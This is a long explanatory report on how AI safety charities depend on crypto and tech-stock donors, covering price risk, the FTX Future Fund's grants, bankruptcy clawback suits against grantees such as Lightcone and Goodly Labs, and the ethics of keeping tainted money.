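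The fall of 2026 suggests that the correlation is well above zero. Chip makers' shares lost about a quarter of their value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Ether also crashed that fall. Nervous investors often sell several kinds of risky assets at once. Still, this is one episode, and chip makers are an imperfect stand-in for the companies whose shares AI safety donors own. If those shares don't trade publicly, a donor may also have to wait for a company-approved sale to turn them into cash, and such sales can become scarce when markets fall.

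In November 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paused its longtermist grants, which are meant to improve the far future. Longterm Wiki attributes the pause to the collapse of FTX and the falling price of shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Open Philanthropy then ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, estimated what it could spend each year over the next 20 to 50 years, and resumed with a higher bar for funding.

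The FTX collapse also left many groups looking for new funders at the same time. After a crypto crash, money can be harder to get even from donors who own no crypto, because more groups are asking for it.

The field's funding now depends less on the price of Ether than on Moskovitz's fortune. In 2025, SFF and Macroscopic gave about 12% of the recorded total. If both had halved their giving, the field would have lost about 6% of its funding. If Coefficient Giving had done the same, the field would have lost more than a third. Moskovitz's arrival in SFF's rounds diversifies their funding but makes the field even more dependent on him.

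AI shares also have a drawback that crypto lacks, because a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI companies could reduce its own donors' wealth if it succeeds. The newer money protects against trouble confined to crypto, such as a failed exchange, but much less against a broad sell-off of risky assets.

### What charities and donors can do about it

Reserves are the simplest remedy. MIRI began 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years, despite two weak fundraisers. A reserve lasts longer than its stated runway if only part of the income disappears. If crypto donors supply a third of a group's budget and stop giving, a reserve of 1.3 years covers the gap for almost four years. Ether took about three years to regain its peak of January 2018, so a reserve of that size, held in dollars, would have covered such a group's lost donations until the price recovered.

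A donor can also promise several years of support in dollars. This moves the price risk from the charity to the donor, who is usually richer and can sell tokens in advance to cover the promise. MIRI's MKR donor went further by handing over all the tokens in 2021. A promise with no money set aside is much less secure, because a donor whose wealth collapses may be unable to keep it.

A pledge tied to a token price can include a minimum in dollars. Tallinn could, for example, have promised 20,000 times the lowest Ether price or $15 million, whichever was greater. That would have raised his 2020 obligation from about $2.1 million to $15 million and made almost no difference in later years. But at the 2020 low, $15 million was worth nearly 140,000 Ether. A high minimum costs the donor most when he is poorest, so few donors are likely to offer one unless they have already set the money aside.

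SFF has also tried matching pledges. In 2025 it made 28% of its recommended funding conditional on recipients raising money from others, and MIRI got $1.39 million of its $1.61 million in this form. Tallinn described the program as an experiment to get applicants to "fundraise more widely", because so many groups were competing for SFF's money. It should work well for a group that finds new kinds of donors, but if the group's other donors also hold crypto, a one-for-one match makes a crash worse, because the group loses two dollars for every dollar they hold back.

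Slower hiring in booms helps too, since salaries are hard to cut. After its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI decided to "grow big and grow fast", aiming to add ten researchers by the end of 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists three new research staff. MIRI wanted to hire faster, but if it had quickly hired all ten, its payroll would have been much larger when its 2019 fundraiser fell short. A cautious group could base its permanent staff on its steadier income and spread a windfall over several years. For example, MIRI could have spent the $1.65 million of crypto from 2017 at $550,000 a year for three years. The drawback is that a larger team might have done some research sooner.

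A crypto windfall can leave a charity worse off than no windfall only if the charity expects the boom to last and so takes on commitments it can't reverse or neglects its other donors. Nobody offered MIRI a steady $1.65 million in place of the crypto it received in 2017, and its other fundraising income didn't fall, so there is no sign that the crypto drove other donors away. Price swings can also help a charity. The 1,050 Ether that Buterin gave MIRI in May 2021 was worth about $4.4 million, but at the December 2019 price it would have been worth about $137,000.

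## FTX: promised grants that were never paid and paid grants that were reclaimed

When crypto prices fall, a charity can expect smaller gifts from its crypto donors, but the FTX Future Fund's grantees lost their donor completely in about a week in November 2022. Some never received the grants they had been promised. Others had already spent their grants when lawyers for FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the creditors, asked for the money back.

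### From a pledge to a payment

Under American law, a promise to make a gift usually isn't binding, because a contract requires each side to give something in exchange. Courts sometimes enforce a pledge to a charity anyway, most often when the charity reasonably relied on it, for example by signing a lease. A few states don't require proof of reliance.

An announced grant is a pledge the funder has made public, which makes it easier to prove but doesn't make it binding. A signed grant is a written agreement that sets the amount, the payment dates and any conditions. A paid grant is money the charity has already received.

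| Stage | If the funder is solvent | If the funder is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Usually unenforceable unless the charity relied on it | At best a disputed claim |
| Announced grant | The same, with better evidence of the promise | At best a disputed claim |
| Signed grant | The charity can often sue for payment if it has met the conditions | A claim to a share of what is left, which the estate can challenge |
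| Paid grant | The charity keeps the money | The charity may have to repay it |

The estate can challenge a signed grant because bankruptcy law lets it cancel promises as well as payments if the donor got nothing in return. Future Fund grantees had a further problem because the fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, a nonprofit later renamed FTX Philanthropy, which didn't file for bankruptcy with the FTX companies. The foundation shut down when FTX collapsed, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, a February 2026 ruling in a clawback suit. A grantee whose agreement was with the foundation therefore had a contract with a defunct organization and no direct claim on FTX.

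The Bankman-Fried family's foundation promised the newsroom ProPublica (2022) $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemic preparedness. It paid $1.6 million but never paid the remaining $3.4 million. In December 2022, ProPublica announced that it would return the money it had received, and it reached an agreement with the estate in November 2023.

An employee who is owed a bonus has a much stronger claim than a charity that was promised a gift. The employee has earned the money, so they are a creditor and can ask for it to go to charity, while the charity usually hasn't earned anything. In January 2026 the bankruptcy court let Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee, direct $650,000 in bonus pay to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The FTX Recovery Trust, which had taken over the estate's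 claims, appealed. It also faced sanctions after losing (Sullivan, 2026, *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss*).

### What the Future Fund gave

The Future Fund opened to applications on February 28, 2022. Bankman-Fried had said FTX would give at least 1% of its fees to the foundation. The estate alleges that most of the foundation's money instead came from Alameda, his trading firm, which had mixed its own funds with FTX customers' deposits. Fortune (2023) reports that an earlier suit against Bankman-Fried and other executives made a similar allegation and claimed the foundation did little except improve their public standing.

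The FTX Future Fund's main experiment was regranting, in which it gave outsiders budgets to award grants on its behalf. It argued that large funders often miss good opportunities that people closer to the work can see. The fund began with 21 regrantors, most of whom had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to use within about six months. By June there were more than 100, some with budgets of only $100,000. When a regrantor recommended a grant, the fund's staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually deciding within 72 hours.

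In mid-June 2022 the fund published these totals, which include some investments. The amounts don't add up exactly because the fund rounded them.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

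The fund's own list has 76 AI grants worth $20 million, or 15% of the total. A higher figure of about $32 million for AI safety circulates, but reaching it would require counting grants from other categories. The higher figure isn't absurd, because some of the $34 million listed under effective altruism probably did help AI safety.

Both figures cover only part of the time the fund operated. In June, the fund expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon, and the FTX Foundation was still paying charities in October.

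More than half of the fund's AI money came through regranting, compared with less than a quarter of its money overall. The average AI regrant was about $180,000, which might pay for one or two researchers for a year. Many of the fund's AI grantees were therefore individuals or small groups with no legal department and little money in reserve.

### The collapse and the emergency money

The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their letter, quoted in Fortune (2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, describes researchers at leading universities who didn't get money they expected, and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

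The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, was in one of the best positions. It still had most of the $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation earlier that year. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy lists a new grant to ARC, also for exactly $1.25 million, dated that November.

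Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, was much worse off. It had received around $4 million from FTX and spent almost all of it on LessWrong, a related forum and offices for researchers. It also had renovation bills for a hotel it was turning into a conference venue, and by early 2023 it had run out of money. Lightcone's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* describes how it cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb helped it survive by giving $1 million each in 2023.

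Individuals had fewer options. Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 to help some former Future Fund grantees change careers, and made separate grants to affected organizations. Help was harder to get because Open Philanthropy had paused its longtermist grants that month.

### How an estate claws back a gift

To claw back a payment, the estate first asks the court to "avoid" (cancel) it and then to order the recipient to hand over the money or its value. The estate can use several legal grounds.

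An actual fraudulent transfer is a payment that the debtor made with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The court looks at the payer's intent, so a recipient who knew nothing about the fraud can still have to return the money.

A constructive fraudulent transfer requires no bad intent. The estate must show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent or in similar financial trouble. If an insolvent company buys $100,000 of computers at a fair price, its creditors are no worse off because the company has the computers, whereas a $100,000 gift to a charity leaves $100,000 less for creditors.

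A preference is a payment of an existing debt, made shortly before bankruptcy, that leaves one creditor better off than it would have been in a liquidation. Gifts rarely qualify, because a donor usually owes the charity nothing. But an installment due under a binding grant agreement could count as a debt, so such an agreement can expose a charity to an extra claim for repayment.

| Claim | Usual look-back period | Payments covered in FTX's case |
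|---|---|---|
| Actual or constructive fraud, federal law | 2 years | Since November 11, 2020 |
| Actual or constructive fraud, Delaware law | 4 years | Since November 11, 2018 |
| Preference | 90 days, or 1 year for insiders | Since August 13, 2022, for outsiders |

Every grant the Future Fund paid was inside the two-year period.

The main defense against a fraudulent-transfer claim is that the recipient took the money in good faith and gave value for it. A charity must show both, but normally it can show only good faith. *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors*, an anonymous forum post, suggests that Alameda did get value because it cared about its grantees' work. This argument is weak because the bankruptcy code defines value in terms of property and debts, and research that the donor admired can't be used to repay creditors.

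Congress has protected some charitable gifts from constructive-fraud claims, including many that amount to no more than 15% of the donor's yearly income. But the protection covers only gifts by individuals, so it doesn't help charities that got money from FTX companies.

The 2026 ruling applied these rules to Goodly Labs, a nonprofit focused on AI. The trust is suing Goodly over $500,000 it received on March 8, 2022 and $185,000 it received on October 17 of that year, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. Goodly argued that the money was never FTX's property because it came from FTX Philanthropy, which wasn't bankrupt. The judge let the claim proceed because the trust alleges that the same insiders controlled FTX and FTX Philanthropy, and that the money left FTX accounts and passed through FTX Philanthropy to Goodly on the same day.

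Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grants with the fraud. The judge reasoned that donations gave Bankman-Fried and his colleagues a good public image, which helped them hide the fraud and attract investors. In 2024 the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware had found that the estate hadn't explained how FTX's purchase of Embed Financial Technologies furthered the fraud. Under this reasoning, a donation to a respectable charity can be easier to connect with a fraud than a business deal, because the donor wanted respectability.

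The judge dismissed the trust's unjust enrichment claim because the trust hadn't alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. The fraudulent-transfer claims could proceed without such an allegation. The judge had to assume at this stage that the trust's allegations were true, so the trust still has to prove them.

### If the grantee has already spent the money

Suppose a small research group received $600,000 from the Future Fund on April 1, 2022. By November it has spent $500,000 of this on salaries. It has $400,000 in the bank, made up of the unspent $100,000 and $300,000 from other donors. This is enough for eight months if it spends $50,000 a month.

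The payment came before August 13, so it can't be a preference unless the group was an insider. But it was within two years of the bankruptcy, the group gave FTX nothing in return, and FTX was probably insolvent. The estate can therefore claim the full $600,000. The group can't defeat the claim by showing that it spent the grant exactly as FTX wanted, because the court can order it to pay from its other money. (Money that other donors have restricted to particular projects may be harder to reach.)

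| Outcome | Paid to the estate | Group's legal fees | Money left | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estate never sues | $0 | $10,000 | $390,000 | 7.8 months |
| Early settlement for the unspent money | $100,000 | $20,000 | $280,000 | 5.6 months |
| Settlement for half after a suit | $300,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 | About 6 days |
| Loss at trial | $600,000 | $150,000 | −$350,000 | None |

These amounts ignore what the group spends on its work while the dispute continues, so its true position would be worse.

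The estate also has a reason to settle. It could collect at most $250,000 from the group after a trial, whatever the court awarded. If the estate had an 80% chance of winning and spent $150,000 on the case, it could expect a net gain of only $50,000. An early payment of $100,000 would be worth twice that. So having little money left partly protects a group that has spent its grant, even though the law doesn't excuse it. But an estate with hundreds of other recipients to pursue may sometimes reject a sensible offer to show them that its threats are serious.

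### What the charities returned

Most of the charities that paid did so without a lawsuit. According to the court-ordered independent review, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), more than 50 nonprofits had paid the estate a total of about $70 million by May 2024. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations. They worked down from the largest and decided that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they could recover.

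| Recipient | Received from FTX or its affiliates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Repaid the full 2022 amount |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | The estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | The estate sued in May 2024, and Lightcone returned about half |
| ARC | $1.25 million | Returned it in 2024, less expenses |
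| Goodly Labs | $685,000 | Suit still active in February 2026 |

Effective Ventures, the umbrella organization for 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, announced a settlement total of $26,786,503. Reports give two different settlement figures because Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one American and one British. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in late 2023 that the American charity had agreed to pay $22.5 million. Comments under his post give a more exact figure of $22.54 million and quote the British charity regulator's figure of $4,246,503 for the British charity. These two amounts add up to the announced total.

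The estate recovered all the money from 2022 but gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. One commenter thought the claims to the 2018 payments were weak, because those payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy and because Alameda may still have been solvent when it made them. If Cleary's $70 million includes the Effective Ventures settlements, they account for 38% of it.

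Some of the FTX money at Effective Ventures was meant for other groups. According to the court papers for the American settlement, suing many of these smaller recipients wouldn't have been worth the cost, and they might have had extra defenses. Someone who receives the money secondhand can keep it by showing that they gave the first recipient something of value in return, in good faith and without knowing that the original payment could be challenged. Contractors who did paid work for a grantee can often show this.

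ARC decided to return its grant soon after the collapse because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside until it knew whom to pay. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, says it also returned all its FTX money under a settlement. Outside AI safety, Fortune (2023) reports that Stanford University was returning its gifts from FTX, which the estate put at about $5.5 million.

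The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, received its FTX money between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. CAIS rejected the FTX estate's request for information about the payments, so the estate asked the court for a subpoena on October 25, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). At that point the estate was seeking documents rather than repayment, and its motion does not establish that CAIS had to return the money.

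Lightcone fought the estate for longer. It says it offered a large part of its remaining assets, and that the estate refused without making a counteroffer. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that FTX and several related companies sued on May 13, 2024. The defendants included Lightcone, the Center for Applied Rationality (the charity through which Lightcone received donations), and the company that holds Lightcone's conference venue.

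Lightcone eventually returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15% on lawyers. On a grant of about $4 million, this comes to some $2.6 million, and Lightcone had almost nothing left of the original money. Open Philanthropy declined to help with a settlement. Jaan Tallinn and an affiliated organization provided $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on later gifts. Tallinn planned to recover $1.29 million by withholding half of whatever the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone. If the fund recommended $1 million a year, this would take more than two and a half years. Lightcone will therefore have paid for work it did in 2022 with donations it would otherwise have received in 2025 or later.

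The anonymous forum post argues that a charity that repays FTX may be able to recover the money. After a clawback, the recipient can sometimes become a creditor for the amount it returned, and FTX's plan expected to pay ordinary creditors in full. If so, there would be little point in making charities pay first. But the post's legal explanation comes largely from a chatbot, and a commenter pointed out that the estate probably owes nothing to a charity that gave nothing in exchange for its grant. The post's author acknowledges that even a charity with a good claim may have given it up by signing a settlement.

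### The deadline and the cases that outlived it

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing, until November 11, 2024, to bring most clawback suits. It sued Goodly on November 8. Neither demand letters nor negotiations extended the deadline. Many small grantees who had received letters but had not been sued were therefore probably safe after that date.

The deadline has exceptions. A recipient may have signed a tolling agreement, which suspends the deadline, usually so that the two sides can keep talking. The court can also extend the deadline, though the estate apparently didn't ask it to. If a grantee passed its money on, the estate generally has a year after canceling the original payment to sue whoever received it next. Grantees in other countries may face longer limits under their own laws, such as in New Zealand, where the limit can be six years.

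The suits filed in time could continue. FTX's repayment plan started on January 3, 2025, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, and the FTX Recovery Trust then replaced the estate as plaintiff. *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that in July 2025 FTX agreed to drop suits against six political organizations over about $28.75 million.

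Goodly's case was still pending in 2026. The February ruling left all the fraudulent-transfer claims in place and gave the trust 30 days to ask permission to try the unjust-enrichment claim again. The amount is small for FTX, but the case matters to other recipients because the judge accepted, at least provisionally, that money from FTX's nonprofit could be FTX's own property.

### Polaris Ventures and FTX's own token

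Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic Ventures) received FTX money differently, through the 11.2 million FTT tokens that Ruairi Donnelly took instead of $562,000 in salary. Two reports trace most of Polaris's early wealth to these tokens. Both rely on the Wall Street Journal, and the figures need some checking.

ABI's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* reports that Donnelly bought the tokens at five cents and that public trading opened weeks later at $1, which made them worth $11.2 million on paper. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that the charity sold at $1 in 2019 and 2020 and made $150 million. The charity can't have made that much by selling at $1, because it would have needed an average price of more than $13. Either it sold many of its tokens later at higher prices, or the $150 million includes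 other gains.

The charity's later accounts make a large FTT holding plausible. An old version of the EA Forum's page on the charity put its assets at around $550 million in September 2021, most of them hard to sell. FTT reached its record price of more than $80 that month, so seven million tokens could account for the whole amount. By July 2022, after FTT had lost more than half its value, the page put the assets at around $200 million. These figures don't prove a large FTT holding, and the charity also owned other assets, including shares in Anthropic. But they fit the claim by the Journal's sources, repeated by CryptoPotato, that most of the charity's wealth came from Donnelly's original tokens.

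The charity's legal position also differs from a Future Fund grantee's. FTX sent the tokens in 2019, outside the two-year federal period but inside the four-year one. Donnelly had given up salary for them, so the charity could argue that FTX received value. The estate could reply that $562,000 was far too little for tokens that were about to trade at 20 times the price. FTX had also only just opened, which would make it harder to prove that the company was insolvent at the time. Polaris also had about $30 million stuck on the exchange when FTX failed, and asked the court to release it.

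Polaris was an important funder of research on how AI systems can cooperate. In May 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports that research. This was less than 3% of Polaris's reported assets in September 2021 and 7.5% ten months later, so Polaris could still afford the pledge after losing nearly two-thirds of its wealth.

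## Crypto wealth as tainted money

FTX's estate could legally demand grants back from people who had done nothing wrong. Whether a charity should take or keep such money is a separate, moral question. Tainted money is money that people think is wrong or risky to accept because of how it was made or who is giving it. Critics of crypto gifts use the idea for at least four different complaints, and an argument against accepting one kind of money often fails when applied to another.

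### Four kinds of taint

| Kind of money | Example | Who lost or suffered | Could the charity give them the money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | FTX grants paid from customers' deposits | FTX's customers | Yes, through the bankrupt estate |
| Won lawfully from losing traders | SHIB that FLI sold | People who bought SHIB and sold it for less | Hardly, because nobody has a list of them |
| From a donor with legal trouble | Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to MIT | The victims of his crimes | It was never theirs, though the charity could compensate them |
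| From an industry with a poor name | Ether that an early investor held for years | Nobody in particular | No |

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. If the estate is right that customers' deposits helped fund the FTX Foundation, much of what the Future Fund gave away was stolen. By contrast, the people who bought SHIB from FLI got the tokens they paid for, and Buterin hadn't created the coin or asked for it.

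Jeffrey Epstein's case shows how a donor's criminal record can taint a gift that isn't the proceeds of the crime, though he had nothing to do with AI safety's crypto money. MIT's Media Lab took money from him although he was a convicted sex offender. According to Philanthropy Daily, a development director wrote in an email that the money "needs to be anonymous", and the lab's director listed Epstein in his official calendar only as "J.E."

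After the scandal, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig sorted donors into four groups: people like Tom Hanks, who got rich by doing only good; companies like Google, which may do good or harm; criminals like Epstein, whose wealth didn't come from their crimes; and people whose wealth came from harmful or immoral acts. FTX belongs in the last group, while SHIB and ordinary crypto fortunes are closer to Google. Lessig saw anonymity as a way to stop bad donors from buying a good name, but in *LESSIG v NYT (Archived)* he insists that taking Epstein's money was a mistake "even if anonymous".

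Most people make similar distinctions. In *When tainted money should fund public goods*, Rahwan and Leuker (2023) gave thousands of Americans one randomly chosen description of a donor each and asked whether an institution should take the gift.

| Donor in the description | Nearest case here | Share who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraudster giving the proceeds | FTX | 18% |
| Person convicted of sexual assault, money from elsewhere | Epstein | 36% |
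| Investment fraudster, money from elsewhere | | 52% |
| Company chief with a disputed record and no conviction | SHIB, crypto in general | 84% |

The matches are loose because none of the descriptions mentioned crypto, and the participants came from an online panel that wasn't nationally representative. The table also doesn't account for a donor's reputation changing after a gift, as it did for FTX's grantees. Bankman-Fried looked like the company chief in the bottom row when they accepted the money, but by the end of the year he looked like the fraudster in the top row.

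### The argument for refusing

The case against taking tainted money has three premises:

1. The donor's gain came from wrongdoing or exploitation.
2. By accepting some of it, a charity benefits from the wrong or polishes the donor's name.
3. A charity should do neither.

The first premise holds for stolen deposits but not for Epstein's gifts if his money came from elsewhere, in which case the objection to them has to rest on his reputation alone. It also fails for most early holders of Ether, unless someone can identify a wrong the particular donor committed. For SHIB, it depends on whether selling a joke coin to people who hope to resell it counts as exploitation.

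The second premise combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. An anonymous gift benefits the charity without improving the donor's image, while a small gift with a big ceremony may improve the donor's image without doing much for the charity. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, lists reputation whitewashing among the main arguments for refusing tainted money. It cites the writer Anand Giridharadas, who thinks generosity has too often served as "a wingman of injustice". FTX is an unusually clear example if, as the judge in the Goodly case reasoned, its donations helped hide the fraud. A grantee that publicly thanked FTX in the summer of 2022 may have made it slightly easier for the exchange to take deposits from new customers.

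As it stands, the third premise forbids too much. A hospital that treats stabbing victims gets paid because of a crime, and nobody thinks it should turn down the work. A more defensible version is that a charity shouldn't keep a benefit that could be returned to the victims, and shouldn't help a wrongdoer carry on. Under that version, it is wrong to keep unspent FTX money or to praise a fraudster who is still in business, but there is little reason to refuse a gift of Ether from someone with a clean record.

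### The argument for accepting

Salvation Army founder William Booth was willing to take all the money he could get, according to Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019). Barsky, writing for social workers, gives the utilitarian reasoning behind this attitude, which is that the right choice is the one with better results. If a gift would buy computers for a children's mental health service, refusing it means the children go without them and the donor keeps the money.

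On this view, refusing a gift also returns nothing to the victims. That is true of Epstein's gifts and nearly true of SHIB. It was true of FTX before November 2022, because a refused grant would have stayed under Bankman-Fried's control. The argument stopped applying to FTX once there was a bankruptcy estate that could pass returned money on to customers.

The philosopher Pudner (2008), answering a question about Mother Teresa's donors, could think of no reasons against taking tainted money except its consequences, and found those reasons weak. They may be stronger for an AI safety group than for a soup kitchen, because a group that advises lawmakers needs them to trust its judgment and motives, while a soup kitchen can serve the same meals whoever funds it.

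Defenders of acceptance also point out that most fortunes are tainted to some degree. Moody and Pratt (2020) note that some people consider any money made through capitalism suspect. A charity that applied this view could accept almost nothing and would have to treat Moskovitz's Facebook shares as warily as Buterin's Ether. But some fortunes are worse than others, so a charity can accept money from a company with a poor privacy record and still refuse the proceeds of a theft.

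The argument from good results has a similar limit. If the good a grant does were enough to justify keeping stolen money, it would also come close to justifying the theft. A charity that uses this argument to keep FTX money needs a further reason why Bankman-Fried couldn't have used it to justify taking the money.

### Selling a meme coin to small buyers

When a charity sells a donated meme coin, the proceeds may come from thousands of small buyers who later lose most of their money. FLI's sale of SHIB looks like an example, but how much its buyers lost is less clear than critics may assume.

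Nobody has published a list of the buyers, and the blockchain shows only wallet addresses. Small investors did own SHIB, because CryptoRelief's organizers worried publicly about harming them. McGregor and colleagues report that some holders attacked Buterin on Reddit for giving his tokens away, while others praised him. Ben Caselin, then head of research at the exchange AAX, called it a "perfect move". He said holders had expected Buterin never to sell because he didn't need the money, but that charity took priority.

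SHIB peaked in late October 2021 at almost nine thousandths of a cent and ended 2022 at about 0.8 thousandths. Someone who bought at the peak and held until the end of 2022 lost about 91%. Buyers of FLI's tokens may have paid far less. If FLI received about 50 trillion tokens, as CryptoRelief did, and sold them for $500 million, the average price was one thousandth of a cent.

| SHIB bought for $100 | Value at the October 2021 record | Value at the end of 2022 |
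|---|---|---|
| At FLI's average price, if it sold 50 trillion | About $880 | About $80 |
| At FLI's average price, if it sold 25 trillion | About $440 | About $40 |
| At the record price | $100 | About $9 |

So the typical buyer of FLI's tokens could have made a large profit by selling that autumn, and might have lost only a fifth of their money by holding on. But many who sold at a profit sold to people who bought near the peak.

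The price history matters less for SHIB traders as a whole. The coin pays no interest or dividends, so traders can take out only what other traders have put in. When FLI took out about $500 million, the remaining traders as a group were left that much short of getting their money back. CryptoRelief's half brought the shortfall to about $1 billion. Some people lost this money even if none bought directly from a charity.

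Refusing the gift would not necessarily have protected the people who bought FLI's tokens. If FLI had burned the tokens, most of these buyers would presumably have bought SHIB from someone else, and at a higher price because fewer tokens were for sale. Their money would have gone to other sellers, such as early buyers with huge holdings. FLI's sale therefore took potential profits mainly from other holders, who had bought a joke coin hoping to sell it for more, and their lost profits are a weak basis for a complaint against a charity.

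People who bought SHIB because of the gifts have a better complaint. The coin's promoters said Buterin's donation to CryptoRelief had given it legitimacy, and some people may have bought it for that reason. If FLI still held tokens when it thanked the Shiba Inu community, its thanks may also have helped support the price at which it was selling. A charity in this position should say nothing that encourages people to buy the coin, at least until it has sold all its tokens.

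The charity could also publish how many tokens it holds and when it plans to sell them. Buyers would then know about the coming supply, but traders could sell first, lowering the charity's proceeds. A reasonable compromise is to announce at the start that the charity will sell everything, and to publish the details after the sale.

### Learning of the fraud after spending the grant

On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the user sawyer posted *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking what grantees owed beyond what the law required. He wanted to discuss the question before the facts were settled, because grantees would have a strong motive to find reasons for keeping the money. He thought he would return the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grant if the money turned out to come from immoral conduct, even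 if that meant canceling projects.

Brad West replied that grantees should return money only if the law required it. He thought they would do far more good with it than the average FTX victim would. Another user, Ruby, objected that this was close to the reasoning that leads people to commit fraud. West answered that fraud destroys the trust that communities depend on, and that an innocent grantee who keeps a grant does no such damage.

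A user called Jason compared the grants to a stolen car. If a thief gives someone's car to a friend, the friend can't keep it just because he would get more use out of it than the owner. Jason added that keeping the money amounts to making an FTX customer donate to a cause that someone else chose. He suggested that before grantees ask a customer to live on $50,000 in savings for the sake of AI safety, they should ask whether they have cut their own savings to that level.

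Geoffrey Miller wondered where the taint would stop. Grantees had paid landlords and grocery stores, and nobody expected the landlords or stores to give anything back. Jason replied that the taint ends, regardless of how many times the money has changed hands, when someone gives fair value for it without reason to suspect a crime, as a landlord does by providing a home. For the same reason, he didn't think grantees had to repay money they had already earned, spent or irreversibly committed.

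Yudkowsky similarly argued, though for a different reason, that grantees didn't have to return money they had already spent. He compared them to a company that had sold FTX electricity and didn't have to refund the bill. He thought grantees who could no longer do the work might owe some of the money back, but advised them to wait to return it until it would clearly reach FTX's customers.

The electricity comparison fits a researcher who lived on a grant better than it fits an organization, because the researcher gave up a year of other work. An organization that spent $500,000 on research it already wanted to do has furthered its own mission, and if it also has large reserves, repaying would leave it much as it was before the grant. Yet even a rich organization hired people and signed contracts because it believed the money was legitimate. It seems to have some duty to repay what it has spent,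 but a much weaker one than its duty to return what is left.

A newcomer to the forum took a harder line in *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, arguing that someone who catches a stolen wallet tossed by a robber should hand it over when the owner appears, even if they hadn't known it was stolen. One commenter thought the grants were more like a scholarship that turns out to have come from a dictator, because the students have already arranged their lives around it. The newcomer later conceded that it was unrealistic to expect grantees to return money they had spent.

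By then the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested, and they still disagreed mainly about unspent money and hardship. Another commenter in the same discussion proposed the useful test of imagining that FTX had funded opera singers. Anyone who would tell the singers to return unspent grants should tell AI safety researchers the same.

The participants also disagreed about when FTX's money became stolen. One commenter thought the exchange had been legitimate until around mid-2022, and that grants made before then were therefore clean. Prosecutors later dated the fraud to 2019, which makes that defense much weaker.

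Michael St. Jules suggested that the major funders should pay on their grantees' behalf. They could afford it, and a few large payments would be simpler than hundreds of small ones. He wanted each cause to repay its own share, because otherwise a fraudster could still shift money toward a favorite cause. If FTX had given $20 million to AI safety and $5 million to global health, for example, AI safety funders would owe the $20 million. This would remove the reward for fraud without ruining individual researchers. But donors who never dealt with FTX would pay for its crimes, and the major funders took on no general duty to repay.

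Miller said the sums were tiny compared with the $10 billion to $20 billion he thought FTX's investors and users might have lost. Jaime Sevilla answered that repayment would show that the community didn't profit from fraud and give it a reason to examine future donors more carefully. Getting back even another 2% of a deposit would also help a customer.

The duty to repay may also depend on how much the customers have recovered. When ARC announced that it would return its grant, it said it might change its mind if customers and creditors were unexpectedly made whole. FTX's later repayment plan promised customers the full dollar value of their claims, but at November 2022 prices, when a Bitcoin cost about $17,000. A customer who had kept one Bitcoin on the exchange was therefore promised far less than it would cost to buy another. This gave a grantee with unspent money a reason to return it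 even after the deadline for most clawback suits had passed.

### Evidence of reputational harm

The best data concern effective altruism, the movement FTX's leaders had publicly identified with. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports a December 2022 survey of the movement's members that the research group Rethink Priorities conducted with the Centre for Effective Altruism. About half of the respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the community and its norms, its central organizations, or their leaders.

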